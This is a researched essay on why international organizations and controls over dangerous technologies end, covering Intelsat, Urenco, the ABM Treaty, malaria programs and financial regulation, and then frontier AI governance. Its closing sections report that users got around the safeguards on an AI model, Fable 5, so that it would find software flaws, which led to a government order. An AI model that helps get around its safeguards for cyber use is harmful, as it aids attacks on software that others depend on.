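Of the 218 organizations that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted as having ended, 47 did so within ten years of founding and about half within twenty. Those are about 8% and 20% of all 561 organizations, though the second figure is slightly too low because the youngest organizations were less than twenty years old in 2015. The organizations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, so the intergovernmental phases of Intelsat (28 years) and Inmarsat (20 years) were of ordinary length for that group, although most organizations last longer.

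The rate has also varied by decade. In the 1940s, 29% of existing organizations ended, compared with 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s.

Dijkstra and Debre call an organization major if at least half of the world's states belong to it, if it has strong powers such as binding dispute settlement, or if it has 50 or more staff. Their 10% figure comes from an existing dataset, in which 16 major organizations had ended. After correcting some entries, they listed 21, or about 14%, but two of those, Euratom and a commission that protects the Moselle river, still exist.

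### Organizations that only appear to be alive

Gray's zombies are the closest statistical match to lapse in practice. These organizations still hold meetings, but their members trade less with one another than a standard economic model predicts from the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar facts. For example, if the model predicts $10 billion of trade and the members trade $8 billion, the organization counts as a zombie that year.

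This is a rough test, since countries may trade little for reasons that no organization can fix. An organization may also succeed at something other than trade. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade but moved into peacekeeping, and many observers consider it the most effective body in Africa in that field.

Researchers also sometimes disagree about which organizations are alive. Gray counts the Arab Maghreb Union as revived in 2013, while Dijkstra and Debre list it as dead since 2007. In a 2026 policy brief, Gray compares an organization's meetings and activities with its past ones to distinguish life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. Even this method might show little change in a body like the Euratom Supply Agency, which kept signing contracts while its monopoly faded.

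Gray found that organizations were more often alive when their staff could act independently and worked in an attractive city. Gray measured a city's appeal by the extra pay the US State Department gives employees for living there. The Caribbean trade organization CARICOM, whose secretariat is in Georgetown, Guyana, has had trouble filling senior posts as conditions in the city have worsened.

### How often do members leave?

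von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across 534 organizations. Withdrawals have not become more common. About 90% of threats to leave came to nothing, and about half of the states that left later returned. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and returned twice, and is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

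States were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from other members' or when their relative power was declining. Nationalism and populism did not consistently predict withdrawal. In January 2026 the United States announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, but only a few of these are among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organizations it belongs to.

A member's withdrawal seldom ends an international organization. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubted that withdrawals generally have this effect. They found that a founding member's exit raises the risk, while an economically powerful state's exit can help an organization survive, partly because the remaining members may agree more easily. These two effects oppose each other when the United States leaves an organization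 it founded. A powerful state's exit can also lead others to leave. After the United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left by 2017.

Withdrawal figures also miss members that undermine an organization from within, as the United States did at Intelsat and France at Euratom.

### What predicts survival?

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organizations last longer if they have many members, worldwide reach or a technical task. In a proportional hazards model, which compares the risk of ending among organizations of the same age, technical or scientific organizations faced about 40% less risk than economic ones. If an economic organization had a 2% chance of ending in a year (again an invented figure), an otherwise similar technical one would have a 1.2% chance. Each additional member lowered the risk by about 3%, but successful organizations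 also attract members, so size may partly result from success.

Debre and Dijkstra found that the size of an organization's secretariat was the main predictor of whether it would end. Organizations with more than 50 staff had a 77% to 90% lower risk, depending on the model. They suggest that a large staff can broker compromises, find new tasks and lobby friendly governments. Treaty clauses that make it easier to leave or to amend the rules had no measurable effect, even though negotiators include them to help organizations survive shocks.

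The staff finding calls for some caution. Debre and Dijkstra had exact numbers for only 100 of their 150 organizations, and most of the gaps were among those that had ended. Where nothing suggested a large secretariat, they assumed a small one, which could exaggerate the risk of having a small staff. They also used the latest staff figures available. Their 2022 list gives Intelsat five staff, which presumably refers to ITSO, the body that remained after privatization, rather than the organization that ran the satellites. In such cases, privatization led to the small staff rather than the other way around. However, they checked older records and found that most organizations had stayed in the same size class.

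A large staff does not always keep an organization open when its main funder wants to close it. The International Refugee Organization, set up as a temporary body in 1946, had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949. The United States, which paid more than half of its budget, wanted to close it, and it ended in 1952.

Researchers disagree about how much wars and other upheavals matter. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, finds that outside shocks are a leading reason international organizations end. Debre and Dijkstra think this is mostly true of organizations with small secretariats. Only four large organizations in their sample ended, but three of them, including the League of Nations, ended after the rearmament of Germany, the Second World War or the end of the Cold War. So even on their account, a large staff is not enough to keep an organization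 going when relations between the major powers change completely.

### Why did Urenco's owners not sell?

Urenco, the European uranium enrichment company, is the surviving arrangement most like the ones that ended. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to develop centrifuges together. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German utilities, RWE and E.ON, share the rest. Urenco combines state control with private ownership and sells its services commercially.

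In 2013 the British government decided to sell its share of Urenco. The Independent reported an expected price of about £3 billion and linked the plan to efforts to cut public debt. The German utilities were considering a sale too. But according to the UK government's *Government to proceed with Urenco sale to realise value for the taxpayer*, a change of ownership required the agreement of all the shareholders and the German government.

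The Dutch government changed its position on selling its Urenco shares more than once. Its *Government wishes to sell shares in URENCO* (May 2013) made a sale conditional on safeguards for nonproliferation, nuclear safety and supply security. In November the government expressed concerns about selling. According to City AM's *Urenco stake sell-off plan stalls again*, the plan then stalled a second time after Mei Li Vos, a member of parliament from the governing coalition, said she saw no reason for a sale.

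ExchangeMonitor's *The Netherlands Moving Ahead with Urenco Sale* (2014) reports that by March 2014 the Dutch government was again planning to sell its stake in Urenco. The government argued mainly that if the other owners sold, the Netherlands could become a minority shareholder alongside private companies. One owner's wish to leave can thus give the others a reason to leave, even if they were content before.

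No sale followed. In January 2018 Urenco denied that it or its shareholders were negotiating with the Japanese government or Centrus, USEC's successor (Urenco 2018). Its ownership was still divided into the same thirds in July 2026, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026).

The need for consent and the Dutch doubts explain the delays in 2013, but they don't explain as well why there was no sale after March 2014, when all the owners were at least considering one. The owners would still have had to agree on a buyer, a price and security rules. Weak demand for enrichment after the Fukushima accident probably made a sale harder too, but it is unclear how much each obstacle mattered.

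A sale might also have changed less than the dispute suggests. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2013) thought a sale was unlikely to spread centrifuge technology, because the three governments, not the shareholders, are responsible for protecting the secret know-how. The treaty thus separates control of that know-how from ownership of the business. Unlike ITSO, the governments that supervise Urenco have their own budgets.

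Even if Urenco's owners never change, they may come to want different things from the company. Most recently, in 2026, the United Kingdom asked Urenco, which enriches uranium for civilian customers, to support the British military enrichment program. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2026) informed the Dutch parliament in June of developments concerning Urenco and the United Kingdom.

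### Other arrangements that lasted

Member states have jointly controlled CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, since 1954. It publishes its research, and its accelerators would be hard to run at a profit, so privatizing it would raise little money. CERN shows that states can share an expensive technology for decades, but it provides little evidence about whether they would do so if investors wanted to buy it.

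The European commission that controlled navigation on the lower Danube is better evidence that a body with real economic power can last. From 1856, it collected dues from ships, borrowed money and issued binding rules. It lasted until 1939, although the settlement after the First World War removed Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey from its membership. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks its authority and expertise helped it survive, because governments could not easily replace its services.

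### What separates the survivors?

Vetoes probably helped to preserve Urenco. By contrast, no single member of Intelsat could block amendments to its treaty, and the US enrichment business had only one owner. But a veto also protects an arrangement that no longer works, as Euratom's long stalemate shows. In general, requiring everyone's consent does not seem to help organizations survive. In Debre and Dijkstra's sample, organizations older than about ten years were less likely to end if they used majority voting than if they decided by consensus.

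Nonproliferation duties were not enough to stop the sale of USEC. Urenco's governments owe such duties to one another under a treaty, and each can refuse a sale it considers unsafe. The treaty and the vetoes together probably matter more than the duties alone.

Urenco survived despite substantial competition. It had only about 31% of the world market at the time of the proposed sale, but its centrifuges were efficient and its share had been growing. Owners have less reason to restructure a successful company, though they can also sell it for more.

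The size of the secretariat is a poor guide to the risk of privatization. Debre and Dijkstra argue, in part, that staff fight closure because they would lose their jobs. But privatization need not threaten managers' jobs and can raise their pay, as it did at USEC. Intelsat's managers supported privatization. A large staff might therefore protect an organization from being dissolved while making it more likely to be sold.

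### Do the general rates apply to a valuable technology?

Most international organizations own little that investors would want to buy. Dijkstra and Debre attribute only two of the 21 deaths of major organizations to privatization, those of Intelsat and an African coffee organization. Inmarsat is not on their list, perhaps because IMSO still meets. Low death rates among major organizations are therefore weak evidence of how often states give up a profitable technology.

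Research on what happens afterwards has a similar limitation. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) found that other institutions took over functions or assets in 21 of 26 cases where a major organization ended. This suggests that cooperation often outlasts the organization. But the paper rates Intelsat as a case of high continuity, even though its satellites stayed in service under a company that Intelsat's members no longer controlled.

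A closer comparison would include only jointly owned bodies with a business to sell. Intelsat, Inmarsat and Eutelsat privatized, while Urenco and Intersputnik, the Soviet-led satellite organization, stayed under shared control. That is three out of five, much higher than 10%, but the list is incomplete and the three privatizations were closely connected. The general rates probably understate the risk for a body whose technology investors want, though there are too few such bodies to estimate by how much.

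## Would controls be dismantled because the danger seems to have passed?

Commercial pressure and changing politics undid most of the arrangements described so far. Control over a dangerous technology could also end because it works. After enough years without accidents, people find it hard to tell whether the control is keeping them safe or the danger has gone away. The costs stay visible because particular companies and taxpayers keep paying them. Support falls, and eventually a government ends the control while the danger is still there.

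The economist Joshua Aizenman made this argument about banking rules during the global financial crisis. In *On Prudent Regulation*, Aizenman (2009) wrote that the better a regulator performs, the less demand there is for its services. Nobody can identify the people who would have been ruined by a crisis that was avoided, so the rules' costs are easier to see than their benefits.

Each step of the argument can fail. People may remember why they adopted a control, or it may be too small a burden for anyone to fight over. A quiet period may also mean that there really is little danger, as it did with the uranium shortage that Euratom's founders feared. The argument therefore needs testing on cases where people recorded their reasons.

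### Was the ABM Treaty a relic of the Cold War?

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited their defenses against each other's long-range missiles. The theory was that neither side would launch a nuclear attack if the other could always retaliate. A country with a nationwide shield might hope to survive retaliation, and its rival would then want more missiles to get through it. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests.

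President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints Bush's remarks, which come close to the argument from apparent safety. Bush said that the Soviet Union no longer existed and neither did the hostility behind the treaty, which was one of the last vestiges of the Cold War. On another occasion Bush called it "a relic of the past", according to Farabaugh and Holmes (2019), in *Did abandoning the ABM Treaty make America safer?*

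But Bush also argued for leaving because terrorists or hostile smaller states might obtain long-range missiles, and the treaty stopped the United States from building defenses against them. In its formal notice to Russia, the United States mentioned the friendlier relationship but based its legal case for leaving on these new threats. The exit clause may partly explain that emphasis, since a country could not leave merely by calling the treaty out of date. Still, Bush's *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2002) repeated both reasons when the withdrawal took effect that June, so the new threats were probably more than a legal formality.

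The wish to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also predated the improvement in relations with Moscow. In the Heritage Foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*, a speaker traces the foundation's work on missile defense to the early 1980s, when relations were bad, and mentions a 1995 report that urged the United States to overturn the treaty. The speaker recalls that people thought the treaty's opponents were "out of our minds" for expecting to get out of it. The end of the Cold War probably removed much of the resistance to leaving, just as it removed Washington's main reason for defending Intelsat.

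The timing also complicates the argument, because Bush announced the withdrawal three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the country was not in a quiet period. The attacks drew attention to a different danger, and the treaty became an obstacle to meeting it, so a disaster does not necessarily strengthen support for existing safeguards.

The United States may have left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty too early. Its relationship with Russia had improved by 2001, but both countries still had enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other, and Bush planned to keep between 1,700 and 2,200 strategic warheads deployed even after cuts. The relationship then deteriorated. In March 2018 President Putin justified a set of new nuclear weapons largely by pointing to the American withdrawal, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears*, although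 existing American defenses could not have stopped Russia's arsenal. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, leaving them without any such limit for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*).

Farabaugh and Holmes, writing for an arms control group, see the withdrawal as the start of this unraveling. That is hard to prove, because relations worsened for many other reasons and Russia might have built the weapons anyway. Their doubts about the benefits are easier to check. The United States had allocated about $142 billion to its missile defense agency since leaving the treaty, and the main system for protecting American territory had succeeded in fewer than 55% of its tests, even though they were highly scripted.

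People on the other side of this debate also think the United States relaxed too soon, but they object to its arms cuts. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2026) calls the optimism behind George H. W. Bush's cuts after the Cold War naive in hindsight. Unlike arms controllers, who saw the treaty as the safeguard, the institute saw the weapons that way. The argument over defenses also continues. Lamb and Grego's *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (2026) opposes the latest American plan for a missile shield.

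### What happens after a long calm?

Public health has many more cases than arms control. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) collected 75 episodes from 61 countries in which malaria increased again after control measures had reduced it. Published accounts attributed 68 of them (91%) at least partly to weaker control programs.

In Sri Lanka, spraying houses with insecticide helped cut malaria from 2.8 million cases in 1946 to 17 in 1963. The country stopped spraying in 1964, in line with the World Health Organization's guidance for places where transmission seemed to have ended. By 1969 it had 538,000 cases. Weak monitoring and the movement of workers into mining and farming areas made the outbreak worse.

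Cohen and colleagues attribute most of the financial and operational failures to an "out of sight, out of mind" paradox, in which success makes the disease less visible, which puts the program at risk. Their figures support this only in part. Of the 68 episodes, shortages of money contributed to 37, complacency or poor execution to 32, war or disaster to 17, and a deliberate decision to stop to another 17, with some overlap. Some of the shortages followed success. Foreign donors phased out their support for Thailand in 1970, after the share of blood samples testing positive had fallen to 1.7%. Within six years the share was back up to 8%. But donors left Ethiopia after a military regime took power, and an American program in Zanzibar ended in the 1980s because people thought it had failed.

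The evidence on causes is also thin, since only 16% of the claims rested on detailed analysis. The malaria record is good evidence that programs often weaken while the danger remains, but weaker evidence that they weaken because they succeeded.

Finance has a longer record. In *Regulatory Cycles*, Dagher (2018) studied ten major booms and crashes since the 18th century and found that governments usually loosened financial rules or supervision during the boom and tightened them after the crash. After the crash of 1720, the British Parliament enforced the Bubble Act, which banned new joint-stock companies without its approval. Parliament repealed the act under heavy lobbying at the height of the 1825 bubble. The crash that followed led to new rules.

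Staffing at American regulators followed a similar cycle, falling almost continuously from the early 1990s until the mid-2000s and rising again after the 2008 crisis. Some of the decline was natural, because agencies had hired many people to deal with an earlier wave of bank failures. Regulation can also loosen without a fall in staff numbers. Ireland's central bank kept spending more on staff during the country's boom while the government openly favored light-touch regulation, which resembles the lapse in practice at Euratom.

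A boom brings profits as well as calm, however. Members of Parliament had invested heavily in the booming companies of 1720 and 1825, and Dagher finds close ties between politicians and bankers in most of the later cases. People who forget about a danger and people who profit from ignoring it may push for the same change, and the record seldom shows which group mattered more. Dagher also chose episodes that ended in crashes, so they cannot show how often governments loosen rules without harm. Sweden's crisis in the 1990s fits the pattern least, and Dagher wonders whether strong institutions can dampen the cycle.

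Calm can also make the danger itself grow. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Low risk as a predictor of financial crises*, used data from 60 countries, going back to 1800 where possible. They found that volatility (how much stock prices swing) predicted banking crises when it was below its usual trend, especially after five such years, though its overall level did not. They attribute this to people borrowing and lending more when they see little risk. Given one case that led to a crisis and one that did not, their measure would rank the crisis case as riskier about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

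*Does Financial Tranquility Call for Stringent Regulation?* (2018) models a similar process. A long period without a crisis makes investors confident, so they take larger risky positions. Each investor ignores the harm that a general collapse would do to the others, so together they take more risk than is good for them. In such a model, the need for rules can increase during the years when they look least necessary.

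A near miss does not always correct the belief that the danger has passed. In 1998 private banks rescued Long-Term Capital Management, a large hedge fund whose collapse could have spread through the financial system. Aizenman writes that people took the rescue as proof that markets could largely regulate themselves. He wrote this just after a much larger collapse, when the mistake was easier to see.

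### Which controls survive quiet years?

Vaccination is a good counterexample. Cohen and colleagues note that many countries still vaccinate nearly all children against diseases such as measles and diphtheria, which few parents there have ever seen. Some parents refuse, but health services routinely plan and pay for vaccination, however few cases there are. Cohen and colleagues also found that of 50 programs that eliminated malaria, only four later suffered a resurgence.

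Aviation safety controls also survived a long period without a disaster. American airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash, and the government kept licensing pilots and certifying aircraft throughout. Passengers know that planes can crash even when none has recently, near misses and accidents in other countries remind them, and airlines lose money if people are afraid to fly. Even so, part of the system weakened. American regulators left much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the planes crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019.

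### How likely is control to end first?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much quiet years could matter. Suppose that each year there is a chance d that the danger ends for good and a chance u that governments dismantle the control. The chance that they dismantle it prematurely, before the danger ends, is u/(u+d).

To see why, take 1,000 imaginary arrangements with u at 3% and d at 5%. In the first year, about 30 lose their control and about 50 see the danger end. Fewer arrangements remain in the second year, but the ratio is still three to five. Over time, three out of every eight arrangements, or 37.5%, lose their control too early. (This ignores the few cases in which both things happen in the same year.)

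Now let u depend on recent events. It is 6% in a quiet year and 1% in a year with an incident, meaning an accident serious enough to remind people of the danger but not a catastrophe. On average, u is 3.5% if half the years are quiet and 5.5% if nine in ten are.

| Assumption (d is always 5% a year) | Average u | Chance of premature dismantling |
|---|---|---|
| Steady pressure to dismantle | 3% | 37.5% |
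| Half that pressure | 1.5% | 23% |
| Half of all years are quiet | 3.5% | 41% |
| Nine in ten years are quiet | 5.5% | 52% |

On these assumptions, a control that prevents more incidents is more likely to end too early. Safety engineers and politicians could therefore both do their jobs well and still cause the control to end sooner.

The formula assumes that the two chances differ between quiet years and others but are otherwise constant, although pressure to dismantle probably builds as memories fade. If u started at 1% and rose by one percentage point a year until it reached 10%, the control would end before an incident in a little over half of cases. The formula also assumes that an incident protects the control, but the attacks of 2001 and the hedge fund rescue of 1998 seem to have done the opposite.

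The value of d matters just as much, and the control itself can change it. If a halt on research delayed safeguards and so cut d from 5% to 2.5%, the chance of premature dismantling would rise from 37.5% to about 55%. If the danger never ended, d would be zero and premature dismantling would eventually happen. But officials who could measure the danger well would rarely end the control before the danger had passed, so u would be low until then.

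Finally, the result is not the chance of a catastrophe, because a government may notice its mistake and restore the control, as Madagascar did when it resumed spraying and brought malaria back down. The formula also treats a control that ends a month early the same as one that ends thirty years early. A low u has a drawback too, since it can keep a control in place long after it is needed. If u stayed at 3% after the danger ended, the control would last another 33 years on average, and at 1.5% it would last another 67.

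### Telling a solved danger from a suppressed one

Quiet years are weaker evidence that a danger has passed than they seem, and they are weaker still when the control works well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that observers think a danger is equally likely to have been solved or only suppressed by the control. If it is only suppressed, an incident still occurs in 5% of years. Twenty quiet years should then raise observers' confidence that the danger is solved from 50% to about 74%. If the control is good enough that an incident occurs in only 1% of years, the same twenty years should raise their confidence to just 55%.

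Malaria researchers look instead at what would happen without the control. They use the basic reproduction number, which is roughly how many people one infected person would infect if nothing stopped the disease. Spraying reduces cases but usually leaves this number unchanged. In Garki, Nigeria, a trial program cut the share of people infected from around 50% to under 5%, but the share returned to around 50% soon after the program stopped. Economic development and stronger health systems can lower the reproduction number over several decades. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* likewise argues that the disease need not return if a country has substantially reduced transmission or greatly improved access to treatment, and keeps those gains.

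Danielsson and colleagues similarly advise watching the causes of financial crises, such as excessive risk-taking, instead of waiting for markets to become turbulent. By this standard, the case for leaving the ABM Treaty was mixed, because the two governments' intentions had changed but they could still destroy each other. Intentions can also change back faster than governments can negotiate a new treaty.

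The most direct way to test whether a danger has passed is to relax a control in one place, keep monitoring, and restore the control if the danger returns. People seldom do this carefully. *Modelling the implications of stopping vector control for malaria control and elimination* found few published studies of withdrawing mosquito control and no completed randomized trials, although many countries had to decide whether to keep paying for it.

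For AI, the underlying causes of danger would include how much computing power and skill someone needs to build a dangerous system, and how reliably developers can predict what a system will do. Under a moratorium, better chips and algorithms could reduce the computing power and skill needed, even during years without an accident. Relaxing the rules in one country would also be a poor test of whether the danger had passed, because a dangerous system might not stay there and nobody could count on restoring the rules afterwards.

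## How is AI different from satellites and uranium?

A government that sells a satellite or an enrichment plant no longer has it, and a rival needs years to build another. A trained AI model is a file, so its owner can copy it, sell access to it or switch it off within hours. The older cases remain relevant because frontier AI also needs expensive hardware and matters to both companies and governments. But some of the pressures that ended shared control of Intelsat and state control of USEC would be stronger for AI, and a few would be weaker.

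### A larger prize and more customers

Forethought puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at more than $600 billion. The gap between individual companies is even wider, as Intelsat sold for $5 billion in 2005, while investors valued the American AI company Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

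Forethought argues that large benefits make an international project easier to set up, because even a small share would be worth a great deal. That seems right, but a valuable share is also tempting to sell later. The proceeds from selling USEC hardly mattered to the federal budget, but selling a company worth $965 billion would raise more than a tenth of a year's federal spending.

AI also has far more customers. USEC sold to power companies and Intelsat mainly to telephone companies, while businesses of almost every kind use AI. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw a model in June 2026, the company objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people". A restriction that affects so many users meets opposition immediately. The opposition may be milder if the restriction covers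 only the newest systems, since people can keep using older ones, as Anthropic's customers could in June.

AI's military uses help nationalized control more than internationalized control. Forethought expects these uses, which include intelligence, cyber operations, drones and weapons research, to matter more than those of satellites. Intelsat lost much of its political purpose when the Cold War ended, but governments are unlikely to lose interest in AI that way. Their continued interest gives them a lasting reason to keep control of their own AI, but also makes them less willing to share the technology.

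### Rivals and copies

Rivals did much to undo the older arrangements for satellites and uranium, and they may emerge faster in AI. Better chips and algorithms keep lowering the cost of matching a given system. If that cost halved every year (a rate chosen for illustration), a system that cost $1 billion to build would cost about $31 million to match five years later. A joint project could stay ahead by improving its own models, but that would not stop others from reaching a level of capability that was already dangerous.

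In the June 2026 dispute, the government acted on a report that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5 and have it find flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same flaws, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The task was also fairly easy, so the result does not show that rivals could match Anthropic's best model on harder ones. But if several companies offer the same dangerous ability, controlling one of them achieves little.

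In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir argues that the red lines and crisis hotlines of nuclear arms control can be applied to AI, but its means of enforcement cannot, because AI depends on data, algorithms and talent that are spread across the world economy. Amir points out that within a year of tighter American limits on chip exports, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone. The controls did not stop China from making advanced chips, but a phone chip is a long way from the computing power that frontier AI needs. Slowing a rival down may be enough if the aim is to gain time.

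A more basic difference is that AI models can be copied. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes a model's weights as the billions of numbers that make it up, which let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy. Someone who steals centrifuge designs still has to build the centrifuges, but someone who steals weights needs only chips to run the model. No government can recall weights once they have spread.

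Weights that stay on a company's servers are much easier to control. Customers send requests and receive answers without holding the model, so the company can cut everyone off at once. A government that lifts a control can therefore reverse its decision later if it only let companies sell access to a model, but not if it let them publish the weights.

### A few suppliers of chips

The United States did not need its allies' technology to build communications satellites. For AI, Forethought notes, it depends on TSMC, which manufactures advanced chips in Taiwan, and on ASML, a Dutch company that makes equipment for producing them. Nobody can currently replace either company. This makes AI easier to control than most software and gives a few governments something like the vetoes that probably helped preserve Urenco.

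But these vetoes could weaken. Forethought adds that the United States might develop its own chip industry or acquire enough chips to build AGI, leaving its allies with less to bargain with. A nuclear reactor needs new fuel every year or two, so a fuel supplier keeps its influence for as long as the reactor runs, but a chip works for years after delivery. Controlling the supply of chips therefore limits how fast a project can grow, but controlling how it uses the chips it already has requires some oversight of data centers.

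### When the technology strengthens its owner

In 1964, everyone who negotiated over Intelsat correctly expected America's lead in satellites to shrink. The Europeans accepted a weak position partly because they expected to bargain from a stronger one later, and the United States tried to make the interim terms last as long as possible.

With AI, the lead might grow instead, because a project with the best AI could use it to do research faster. Forethought observes that if American dominance grew over time, the United States might be less willing to trade later influence for early control. Rivals might also fall too far behind to pressure the project, which would remove the most common cause of unwinding. Lock-in would then be a bigger worry than premature dismantling.

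Power could also shift inside a joint project. The state that hosted the data centers might no longer need the others, and Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive advantage. The older cases are a poor guide because neither satellites nor enriched uranium helped their owners invent better versions. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since rivals can use AI for research as well.

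Advanced AI might also help overseers. Forethought suggests that AI could monitor whether anyone was using a shared model for military purposes. A small agency with good access to a company's records could use AI to check far more of them than its staff could read, though ITSO would still have lacked the data that Intelsat withheld.

### Could a government take AI back?

The United States could recover Landsat largely because it still owned the satellites. In AI, by contrast, companies lead development and, as Forethought notes, private owners hold almost all of the specialized chips. To take over the work, a government would have to buy or seize data centers and persuade researchers to stay.

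A government that had built its own model and then privatized it would have one advantage, because it could keep a copy. The copy would soon be out of date unless the government also kept chips and skilled people, much as NASA's continuing expertise helped with Landsat. If the weights had spread in the meantime, the government could regain the ability to run the model but not exclusive control of it.

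Stopping a model is much easier than taking it over. In June 2026 the US government got two models switched off within hours, without owning any part of them. This power may matter most for preventing a catastrophe, but it works only on companies the government can give orders to, and only for models they have not released for others to run.

### How long have government controls on AI lasted?

No government has owned the leading AI systems, so the recent record consists of orders and regulations, which are much easier to reverse than ownership or a treaty. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, whereas selling USEC took an act of Congress and a share offering, and amending Intelsat's treaty required two-thirds of its members. The short lives of some AI controls therefore don't show that a treaty would be equally short-lived, but they suggest how quickly the United States,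 on which most plans for shared control depend, can change policy.

| US control | Start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on safe AI | October 2023 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule on chips and model weights | January 2025 | The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed most of it in November 2026 |
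| Limits on selling advanced chips to China | October 2022 | Commerce has mostly tightened them, but eased them for some chips in January 2026 |
| License requirement for two Anthropic models | 12 June 2026 | Commerce lifted it on 30 June 2026 |

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked it on Trump's first day back in office, along with 77 other Biden administration actions. Its opening statement of purpose criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate policy but does not mention AI. A control on AI can thus end as a side effect of an election, which none of the controls in the five older cases did.

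The AI diffusion rule would have required licenses to export advanced chips to most of the world, and to export the weights of the most advanced models. Two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

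Despite that title, the rule was still legally in effect a year later because Commerce had not formally repealed it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The rule had lapsed in practice, as happened at Euratom, though the lapse began before companies had to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the formal repeal came on 19 November 2026 and removed the control on model weights.

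Limits on selling chips to China have lasted longer. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes a clear trend toward stricter controls since October 2022, though "in fits and starts". The main loosening came in January 2026. Until then, the Commerce Department had by default refused licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips to China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review. In March the department also dropped a draft rule that would have required its approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official called the draft preliminary, so dropping it was hardly a reversal of policy.

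The rule that repealed the diffusion rule also tightened the limits on China. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center worldwide that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Diplomacy seems to have influenced the timing of such restrictions. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

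The limits aimed at a rival country survived a change of president, but the 2023 order, which bound American companies, and the diffusion rule, which also bound friendly countries, did not. A few cases can't establish a pattern, but this pattern would make sense because domestic companies and allies can lobby Washington more effectively than China can. If it is real, it is bad news for plans to control frontier AI, which depend on governments restraining their own companies.

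### The order that lasted eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defending software against attack. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

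The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. Amazon researchers had found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that this technique made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only minor flaws. It later wrote that the government's own AI testing center considered both Anthropic's old and new safeguards very strong.

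On 26 June, Commerce let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on Fable 5. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models, report serious weaknesses quickly and provide computing power for joint research.

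The new filter gave the government a safety reason to lift the order, but it also had commercial reasons. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Rozenshtein thought a long ban might shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation had also criticized the order, according to Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026). It is hard to tell which of these mattered most, partly because the order included no public condition for lifting it. Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

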